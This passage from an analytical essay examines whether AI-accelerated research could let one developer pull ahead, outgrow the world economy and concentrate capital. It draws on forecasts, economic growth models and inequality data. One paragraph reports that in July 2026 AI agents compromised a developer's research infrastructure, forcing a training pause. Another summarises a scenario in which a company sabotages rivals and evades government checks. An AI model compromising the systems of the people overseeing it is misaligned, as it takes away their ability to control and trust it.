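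That estimate depends heavily on the method used. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. The index mostly covers well-defined tasks, and the study had no control group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the strongest part of the case.

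The OpenAI and METR studies make it likely that AI is speeding up AI research. They are much weaker evidence that any developer's lead is growing, because each covers one developer and neither compares that developer's speed with a rival's.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later stages of training turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), while acknowledging that it would show competitors where OpenAI stood. METR's Cotra and Denain analysed the figures with a colleague in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and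 by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

A break that sharp can be explained without a feedback loop, though it looks like the start of one. A user of the forum LessWrong argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing explain most of the fall. The timing fits this account well, though agents could also have helped clear the backlog.

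Loss is a poor measure of a developer's lead. It leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Conversely, two capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use long outputs.

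### Changes of leader

No developer pulled away from the rest in 2024, as one should have if a strong feedback loop had been running for years. OpenAI began the year in front. Korinek and Vipra record that Anthropic briefly took first place in a ranking by users in March, and Google DeepMind took it in early August. OpenAI regained first place each time, often by releasing an update soon after losing it, so the lead changed at least four times in eight months. At the end of 2025, the best models from Google and OpenAI scored 154 and 152 on Epoch AI's capability index, with overlapping margins of error.

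These changes are weak evidence about the future, because agents were doing very little of the research at the time. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even so, most of the evidence on how quickly followers catch up comes from before the loop could have had much effect.

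### What could hold the leader back

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI's September report calls computing power a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power, so AI agents don't explain the whole increase.

How much this slows the loop depends on whether more thought can replace experiments. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that once AI systems contribute as much research effort as people do, their contribution would grow about 25-fold a year, with tenfold growth from running models more efficiently multiplied by 2.5-fold growth from adding chips. Human research effort, by comparison, grows by less than 5% a year. Suppose that computing for experiments also grows 2.5-fold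 a year. If every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, research speeds up 2.5-fold. If thought and experiments contribute equally and can partly replace each other, it speeds up by √(25 × 2.5), or nearly eightfold.

Scarce computing doesn't necessarily help followers either, because it favors whichever developer has the most chips, and that may be the leader. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

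Research also tends to get harder. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving only because companies kept hiring more researchers. At that rate, a one-off doubling of research speed from AI would offset about ten years of growing difficulty, so AI's help would have to keep increasing for progress to keep accelerating.

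The best-supported objection is that several developers are automating research at once. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both took on much more of the work during 2026. A follower that automates its research six months after the leader stays six months behind, so even a strong feedback loop need not produce a single winner. To widen its lead, the leader would need an advantage that its rivals could not reproduce at the same level of capability, such as far more computing power or a method they failed to discover.

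Methods for training models to reason at length before answering have been hard to keep secret. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained this way, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained it. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures at about the time developers adopted these methods. The acceleration began with one company's discovery and spread across the industry within months.

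People carry knowledge between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Automation could reduce these leaks. If agents do most of the research, a company can let fewer people see how the whole system works, and the agents can't leave for a rival. Developers already guard this knowledge closely. For example, Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to remove information that could speed up other developers.

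A leader may also have to slow down because its models are dangerous. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra models because they might have critical hacking abilities. Computing devoted to them fell by 59% in a week, but researchers moved most of the freed computing to other models, so the restrictions delayed one line of research much more than they reduced research overall. Pachocki has also proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. A limit that bound only the leader would let followers catch up. Kaplan worries that a limit based on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning.

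### Keeping the best models inside the company

Developers have models that they haven't released, so rankings of public models may understate how far ahead a developer is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress at Anthropic had jumped once and then returned to its old rate, but that the acceleration looks sustained when internal models are included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.) Mowshowitz also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks that the companies apply something like 10,000 times as much computing to their models as outside users can.

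A leader that withholds a model denies followers its answers, which they could use for distillation, and its help with their own research. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for three months before selling it. A follower that depends on the leader's products starts three months later, and its lag rises from six months to nine. The lag then stays at nine months because the delay is the same for every model. At twice the old pace, those three months amount to six points.

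Never selling the best models would have a stronger effect but would cost the leader its revenue. Without customers, Anthropic could hardly meet its commitments to buy computing. Google could more easily afford to lose that revenue, because most of its profit comes from other businesses. A developer might also keep its best model for its own use and sell weaker ones, as long as its rivals don't offer customers something better.

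Even complete secrecy would not cut off every competitor. OpenAI, for example, has strong models of its own and doesn't need Claude to automate its research. Secrecy would most threaten the lower-cost developers that learn from the leaders' outputs. It would probably leave two or three frontier developers close together, with a wider gap behind them.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal figures and projected that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. He extrapolated far ahead from only a few months of data, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. But cautious forecasts have also been too low. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher,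 had expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's central estimate.

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but accepts that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as the number of experiments its researchers run. It expects that as agents take over the easier tasks, those hardest to automate will take up more of the researchers' time and slow the rest of the work.

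Growth in computing will also meet limits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before power shortages or other obstacles stop them. Counting both added computing and better training methods, it projects growth of about fivefold a year over a decade, down from at least tenfold a year until 2025. But the projection assumes that methods keep improving in the same proportion to added computing, and a strong feedback loop would make them improve faster.

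Several developers could go through an intelligence explosion a few months apart, so none of these forecasts settles whether one company would lead. But the faster the explosion, the more progress a lead of a few months would represent. At roughly the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lead equals a year of progress at the old rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If AI research itself ran ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate, even if every follower accelerated on schedule.

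## Whether one company could outgrow the world economy

A lead in AI research would matter most if the leader could turn it into factories, power stations and laboratories before anyone else caught up. The extreme claim, that one company could produce more than the rest of the world combined, depends on this step. Tom Davidson makes a detailed case for it in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The article is mostly about countries, but an appendix concludes that a single company could plausibly outgrow the world and probably won't.

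### Growth that speeds up with size

Rich economies have grown roughly exponentially for generations, by a similar percentage each year. If two economies produce 60 and 40 units and both grow by 3% a year, the first always produces 60% of their combined output.

Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. A country can already turn output into more machines, but it can't manufacture the workers to run them. If it could, more output would buy more labour, which would produce more output and more research. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. A simple way to write this is

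dY/dt = aY^(1+e)

where Y is output, a sets the overall pace and e measures how much size speeds up growth. The growth rate is aY^e. If e is zero, size makes no difference and growth is exponential. If e is above zero, the larger economy grows faster and its share rises.

With e = 1, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − aY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output. In the table, the larger economy starts with 3% growth and the smaller one with 2%, and they don't exchange goods or technology.

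| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

A few months later the larger economy's output becomes infinite, when the smaller one's has reached only 120. Weaker feedback slows the divergence. With e = 0.5 and the same 3% start, the larger economy's output takes twice as long to become infinite, and by then the smaller one's has reached almost 1,200.

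No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must fail at some point. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) cites a 1960 paper in which von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. Population growth began to slow within a decade of the 1960 paper.

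Davidson's argument requires only a period of very fast growth, during which a fixed lead in time becomes a much larger lead in output, as it does with AI capability. At 3% growth a year, an economy 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path and eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much.

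### Why robots alone are not enough

Robots that build robots produce fast growth, but they don't by themselves make the growth rate rise. If a factory can build a copy of itself in a year, a thousand factories can build a thousand copies in the same time. The number of factories doubles each year, which is ordinary exponential growth. For e to be above zero, the economy also has to get better at making copies as it grows, mainly through new ideas.

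*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives the condition for AI research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power devoted to improving it, so that the amount of AI labour is CA. Then

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

where δ is a constant, λ measures how much extra labour speeds up research, and β measures how much harder research gets as software improves. With C fixed, e is λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, e is 0.3 and progress accelerates. If β is 1, e is −0.2 and the growth rate falls.

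Whole economies can meet a similar condition in theory. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), for example, models an economy in which production generates data, firms use the data to automate more tasks, and output can become infinite in finite time. But the results of such models depend on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has observed that rate in an economy where machines do most of the work.

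### Starting from one per cent

A company's small size works against it in this argument. If a company produces 1% of world output and the rest of the world trades as a single economy, then with e = 1 the rest of the world's output reaches infinity when the company's has grown by only 1%. The company would outgrow the others if they were 198 isolated economies, each producing 0.5% of world output, because it would be twice the size of any of them. But countries trade and share technology.

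Davidson raises the same objection for countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so a trading bloc of all other countries would outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest without trading with them. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could reach that level, because Britain's share rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. A similar gain relative to other countries would take the United States to about 72%. The comparison is weak, because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from 1%. A bloc of the United States and its allies looks more plausible, as they already produce about half of world output.

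A company can't start with half the world's output, so it has to grow by a different law from everyone else, using technology that others lack. Suppose it produces 0.1% of world output and doubles every year while the rest grows by 3%. It matches everyone else when

0.1 × 2^t = 99.9 × 1.03^t

which takes about 10.4 years. The starting point is not far-fetched. It would be about $120 billion a year at today's size, and Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, although part of that paid for its suppliers' output.

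The hard part is doubling ten times while nobody else does. If the company's rivals adopted its methods after five years and then doubled every year too, its share would stop rising at just under 3%, which is still far more than any company has today.

### The race to own half the world's capital

In an appendix, Davidson describes how a company might get the exclusive technology it needs. It would first automate AI research and pull ahead, then keep its lead by buying most of the world's AI chips or winning favourable regulation. It might also sabotage its rivals. For a time, it would control nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, because AI systems would do far more of it than people.

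Cognitive labour produces little without machines, buildings and power. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, so the company can't simply buy half of it. Suppose it acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival develops equally good AI. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by then.

The $1 trillion is the easier part, since Anthropic's existing spending commitments come close to that amount. However, those commitments are for rented computers, which don't build factories. The time needed to overtake the rest of the world depends mainly on how quickly capital can double. These figures assume that everyone else's capital grows by 3% a year.

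| Time for the company's capital to double | Time for $1 trillion to match the rest of the world |
|---|---|
| 1 month | Just under 9 months |
| 3 months | A little over 2 years |
| 1 year | 9 years |
| 2 years | 19 years |

With a lead of only six months, the company's capital would have to double about every three weeks. The first doubling could take longer if later ones came faster. If the growth rate doubled each time capital grew eightfold (e = 1/3), the company could finish in nine months with an initial doubling time of 2.4 months.

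Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year, not a month, soon after AI could do all human work. A later note in the article calls fast doubling more plausible, because the company would start building with the much better AI available after an intelligence explosion. This strengthens the argument but also makes it depend on two explosions, one in software and one in manufacturing, with the same company ahead in both.

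### How quickly factories could copy themselves

The best numerical case for very fast industrial growth is Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used 2017 US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment each uses to calculate how fast the economy could grow if robots did all the work and almost all output went into building more capacity. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

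The calculation assumes no new technology. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in about six weeks, so investors would have a strong reason to build more.

Materials would slow this growth less than one might expect. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

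The early years would be much slower, however, because the world has few robots and a limited supply of the machine tools needed to make them. Binder estimates that even if suitable AI arrived today, electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. A company with a lead of six or nine months would lose it before the first doubling.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about this work. According to a note with the forum version, Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but not how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables record what industries need but not whether firms could obtain permits, connect power lines and reorganise production at that speed.

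### Weak links

Many growth economists expect a much slower acceleration because they think the hardest tasks to automate will hold back the rest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this assumption. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate.

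The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, consider what would happen if machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. GDP would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

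If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP and the elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and other inputs (σ) is 0.3, infinite productivity in all cognitive work would raise GDP by less than a fifth. GDP would rise by 50% if σ were 0.5 and more than triple if σ were 0.75.

The calculation leaves out the people who no longer have cognitive work to do. Some of them could move to the remaining tasks, which would raise output further. Binder makes a similar point about factories. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labor.

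Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth in a model in which automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Automating the weak links takes about 40 years from the simulation's start in 2020, so these tasks delay explosive growth even when they don't prevent it.

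Tasks that always need people would also limit how much a company could earn from its machines. As machine-made goods became plentiful, their prices would fall, and people would spend more of their income on what remained scarce. In the simulations where people must always do 3% of tasks, the share of income going to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero. A company could then make almost all of the world's factory goods and still receive only a small part of world income. If machines can do every task, the owners' share rises to 100%.

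Physical output may matter more than income for some kinds of power. A hundredfold increase in factories might raise GDP only modestly if the number of nurses and teachers stayed the same, but the factories' owner could build far more weapons than any rival. Binder deliberately measures goods rather than GDP, so Binder's forecasts and the economists' conflict less than they seem to.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a scenario in which, by 2030, robots can do every task in autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario an average probability of 14%, and the median economist expected American growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 if it happened. Such slow growth is hard to reconcile with factories that can copy themselves, unless regulation, slow construction or a shift in spending towards human services limits growth.

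*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews nine objections to very fast growth and finds most of them unlikely to be decisive. But it warns against high confidence in such growth, and lists regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main uncertainties. This seems a fair reading of the evidence on overall growth. The case that one company would receive most of that growth is much weaker, because the company would have to buy from, sell to and operate among everyone else.

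### Suppliers

A company that needs land, electricity, chips and skilled workers has to pay the people who supply them. If half the value of what it makes goes to outside suppliers, the company can never account for more than half of world output, however fast it grows, because its suppliers' income grows just as fast.

Some suppliers could demand a large share of the leading AI developer's gains. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. If ASML expected another developer to catch up within six months, it could reject a poor offer from the leader and wait. The leader might try to buy ASML, or pay ASML's suppliers to work for the leader instead. But ASML built its factories with many years' worth of parts, so even very capable AI would probably need months to replace those factories.

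Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside any one country, let alone any one company. Davidson expects American AI systems to help German workers use German factories to build better machines, including robots. The German firms may keep most of the gains if several AI developers compete for this business, but a single developer could charge a monopoly price and use the profits to buy factories. The German government could still tax the robots, because they would be on German soil.

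### Imitators

When a company sells its products to other firms, it also gives them a chance to learn how its technology works. A customer can take a robot apart, and a rival can train its own model on the answers of the company's model. Davidson considers this spread of technology the strongest objection to the argument about countries, and thinks preventing it would require a large, well-coordinated effort.

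*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), from the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. Britain tried to protect its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. But Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, sailed to America in 1789 and helped build a working mill in Rhode Island the following year. By 1900 the American economy was larger than Britain's. Even so, technology spread slowly enough for Britain to stay ahead for decades, and much of Asia and Africa took far longer to industrialise.

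AI could make imitation slower relative to invention. If the leader's research runs at a hundred times human speed while competitors still take six months to understand a new machine, the machine will be obsolete before they can copy it. The counterargument is that competitors would have AI too, and copying a finished product should be at least as easy to speed up as inventing it. Which view is right depends on whether competitors' AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Frontier developers have so far stayed within months of each other, which suggests that competitors could keep up, unless a lead of a few months comes to represent decades of progress.

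Davidson notes that a company could keep secrets more easily than a country because it can refuse any sale that would help its rivals. A government would have to stop thousands of firms from making profitable deals. But the company needs sales to pay for its first trillion dollars of capital. It might sell medicines, films and software while keeping its best models and robots to itself.

### Unclaimed resources

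Davidson's other route to dominance is to seize resources that nobody owns yet, such as the high seas, new patents and especially energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. If technology made the rest usable and materials didn't run short, output could grow about a billionfold, and whoever controlled that energy would have an economy far larger than Earth's.

The argument is strongest as an explanation of how a country could keep a lead it already has. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output because its technology is better. Once it reaches the limits of technology, others can catch up and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90% of the solar system's energy by then, its advantage could last. If everyone claims resources in proportion to their output, however, a country with 60% of output gets 60% of the resources and doesn't pull further ahead. To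 go from 60% to more than 90%, it would have to arrive first and be able to exclude the others. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether space offers that kind of advantage.

SpaceX already combines a large rocket business with an AI developer, so a company could conceivably get there first. It would still be subject to governments, though. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space and makes them responsible for supervising their own companies there. The company would have to launch from some country's territory for years before it was beyond the reach of every government and the treaty could no longer stop it.

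### Taxes, embargoes and force

The company would be most vulnerable while it was building on Earth. A government could tax its output, cut off its electricity, block its imports or take over its factories. Davidson sets aside military action in the argument about countries, but acknowledges in the appendix that governments would have strong national security reasons to intervene. The company would have to persuade them not to, perhaps by making them depend on its services.

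Taxes alone could slow a company's growth considerably. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every 20 months instead of every 12. If a government took the other half in tax, a company starting at 0.1% of world output would need about 18 years, rather than ten, to match the output of the rest of the world. The government would also have as much to spend each year as the company had to reinvest.

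Binder argues that no country could suppress automation for long, because another would allow it and become much richer. This is a good reason to expect automated factories somewhere, but it doesn't show that one company would own them all. A country that welcomed the company could still tax it, demand a share of ownership or invite its rivals.

Even an enormous economic lead doesn't guarantee control over a state with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate terms to it. A company with better technology might eventually be able to disable nuclear weapons or defend against them. Until then, it would need governments to tolerate its growth.

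Very fast growth would leave governments little time to decide how to respond. The antitrust case that broke up AT&T took more than seven years to settle, while a company that doubled its capital every month would have about 4,000 times as much after one year. But factories on that scale are hard to hide, and a government can cut off their electricity in a day.

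## What changes when owners no longer depend on workers

Governments have limited the power of owners, and so has owners' need for workers, managers and customers. Workers could strike. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days, until the company, then the world's largest carmaker, recognised their union. Managers knew things that head office didn't, and customers spent the wages they earned. AI that could do most human work would weaken all of these checks, even if many developers sold it for little more than cost. Power would then shift to the owners of capital (machines, buildings, land and companies), and could become more concentrated than ever before without anyone having a monopoly on AI.

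AI developers still depend on their own workers. After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as CEO in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within a week. A company whose AI agents did its research could ignore such a threat.

### Local knowledge and central control

In a 1945 essay, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A haulier knows which truck is coming back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which customers will accept a substitute. Much of this knowledge is hard to put into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the planner. Hayek was arguing against socialist planning, but the same problem limits how large a company can grow before its head office makes bad decisions.

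In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens if AI can record this knowledge and process it centrally. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a café chain. Everyone can make efforts that no contract can fully specify, such as learning a neighbourhood's tastes. Managers who own their cafés try harder, because they could keep trading if they fell out with headquarters. Central ownership weakens that incentive but lets headquarters coordinate the branches.

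If the managers' knowledge can't leave their heads, local ownership always produces more in the model, because headquarters can't run a café without its manager. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, the answer depends on four quantities. Let λ be the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of effort, and α the fraction of that value, before coordination, that a manager could achieve without headquarters. N is the number of branches, and K is the number that headquarters can keep track of. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

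λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If headquarters can follow only 25 cafés in a chain of 100, and α is 0.2, coordination has to multiply the value of effort by about 4.8 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets headquarters follow all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough.

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The larger firms need not be AI developers. A retailer that rents the same AI as its competitors could use it to run far more shops. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't measure λ, so we can't tell from the model how many industries would centralise.

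Their early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to instruct each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store stocked. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of American retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017. The ten largest American companies made up about 38% of the stock market's value in 2025, double the top ten's share in 2010.

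These trends fit the predictions, but most of them predate generative AI. Concentration in manufacturing and mining also rose before the 1970s, when computers could do little to help a head office. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite more direct evidence that firms investing heavily in information technology grow larger, mainly in sales rather than headcount. But this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on computers. In an early trial of AI as a manager, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop, which failed to make a profit.

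Several conditions would still favour local decisions. People are better at some physical and social tasks, such as reading a customer's face. AI has little data to learn from in rare situations, so a radiologist may read an unusual scan better than an AI system. A rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Laws may require a licensed doctor or pilot, and people may insist on a human judge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy. That seems plausible where the obstacle is technical, but a legal requirement can remain however capable AI becomes.

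Knowledge can also move outwards, from large companies to small ones. Cheap AI could give an independent café much of the expertise of the accountants, lawyers and analysts that only a chain could once afford. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026), a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes a scenario in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and start-ups get the best tools. He cites an experiment in which professionals who used AI finished writing tasks in 40% less time and the quality of their work was 18% higher. Those who had done worst without AI improved most. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow this way, but think the centre keeps its advantage where branches depend heavily on one another. A lawyer working alone may therefore gain from AI while a small delivery company loses to a national network.

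### How income divides between labour and capital

Labour's share of income is what people earn by working, and most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain the division with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and hands to swing them become more valuable. If hammers could swing themselves, more of them would stay useful and the hands would lose their advantage.

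The elasticity of substitution, σ, here measures how easily capital can replace labour. Under the formula economists usually use, the ratio of capital's income to labour's changes in proportion to

(K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is now the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. Its capital then grows tenfold, while its workforce and technology stay the same.

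| Elasticity of substitution | Total output | Workers' income | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth in capital | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 156 | 146 | 94% |
| 1 | 251 | 151 | 60% |
| 2 | 348 | 112 | 32% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 460 | 60 | 13% |

Workers' share of total income can collapse even if their own income doesn't fall. With an elasticity of 2, they earn nearly twice as much as before but receive only a third of the total. Their pay would fall only if technology changed, for example if a machine could do a worker's job for less than the current wage.

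The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich accumulate capital faster than everyone else. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. Accumulating more capital therefore lowered its return and raised wages. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove this check on inequality, after which the owners' share would approach 100%.

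However, some human work may remain scarce and necessary. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share of income could then rise, as it eventually did in Jones and Tonetti's simulations when a few tasks always needed people. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* argues that people will go on creating work that others value. A machine can't replace a singer whose audience wants a human. But the market for such work might support a few stars and leave most people without a living, so a high labour share wouldn't guarantee good wages for everyone.

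In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel's argument bundles together several questions, including how fast equipment wears out. Owners have to use some of their income to replace worn-out equipment, which leaves them less to spend on other things. If a data centre earns $100 million a year and needs $60 million of new chips to keep going, its owners have $40 million left.

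Labour's share of output in US businesses outside farming is already at its lowest since the data series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026. At the end of 1960 it was 66.2%, according to Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows a fall of 1.6%, or nearly one percentage point, over the past year. Workers' hourly pay still rose by 1.0% after inflation, but output per hour rose by 2.1%.

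AI probably explains little of this decline so far. Labour's share began to fall in 2001, Barr said in a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He gave three possible causes: technology that reduces the need for workers, industries with fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power. Changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital also account for part of the fall. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). The record low is therefore a poor test of Trammell and Patel's forecast, but it means workers would enter an age of automation with an unusually small share of income.

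### Who owns the capital

If all income came from capital and all capital earned the same return, income would be as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

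They expect inequality to rise above a Gini coefficient of 0.75, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes. A cheap house doesn't help make robots or chips, whereas company shares would benefit directly from automation. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is already well over 0.9. Rich families also tend to save more and earn higher returns. If one family's capital grows by 8% a year and another's by 5%, the ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 25 years.

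Pension savers also own some of this capital, so part of the gains would reach ordinary households, but ownership is very uneven. The Federal Reserve's 2025 survey found that the richest tenth of households held nearly three-quarters of American wealth and the bottom half about 2%. The 40% of households between these two groups held 17% of publicly traded shares by value. If AI added $10 trillion to the value of the shares that American households own, and they gained in proportion to their holdings, this middle group would gain about $32,000 per household, the top tenth roughly $600,000, and most of the bottom half little or nothing. *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* (Beren, 2026) reports that only 19.0% of families owned shares directly in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000.

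Trammell and Patel also worry that the fastest-growing companies stay private, so small investors can't buy their shares. They give xAI as an example, but its owner, SpaceX, has since gone public, and so has Anthropic. Pension funds can now buy shares in both, but earlier investors and employees had already made most of the gains to date. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst 2026) reproduces the financier Steven Rattner's calculation that Anthropic's 5,300 founders and employees held $433 billion of its shares after the first day of trading. The poorest third of American households, about 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gap in living standards, because many of those families have debts that cancel out other families' savings. But it shows how few people can hold a very large claim on AI's profits.

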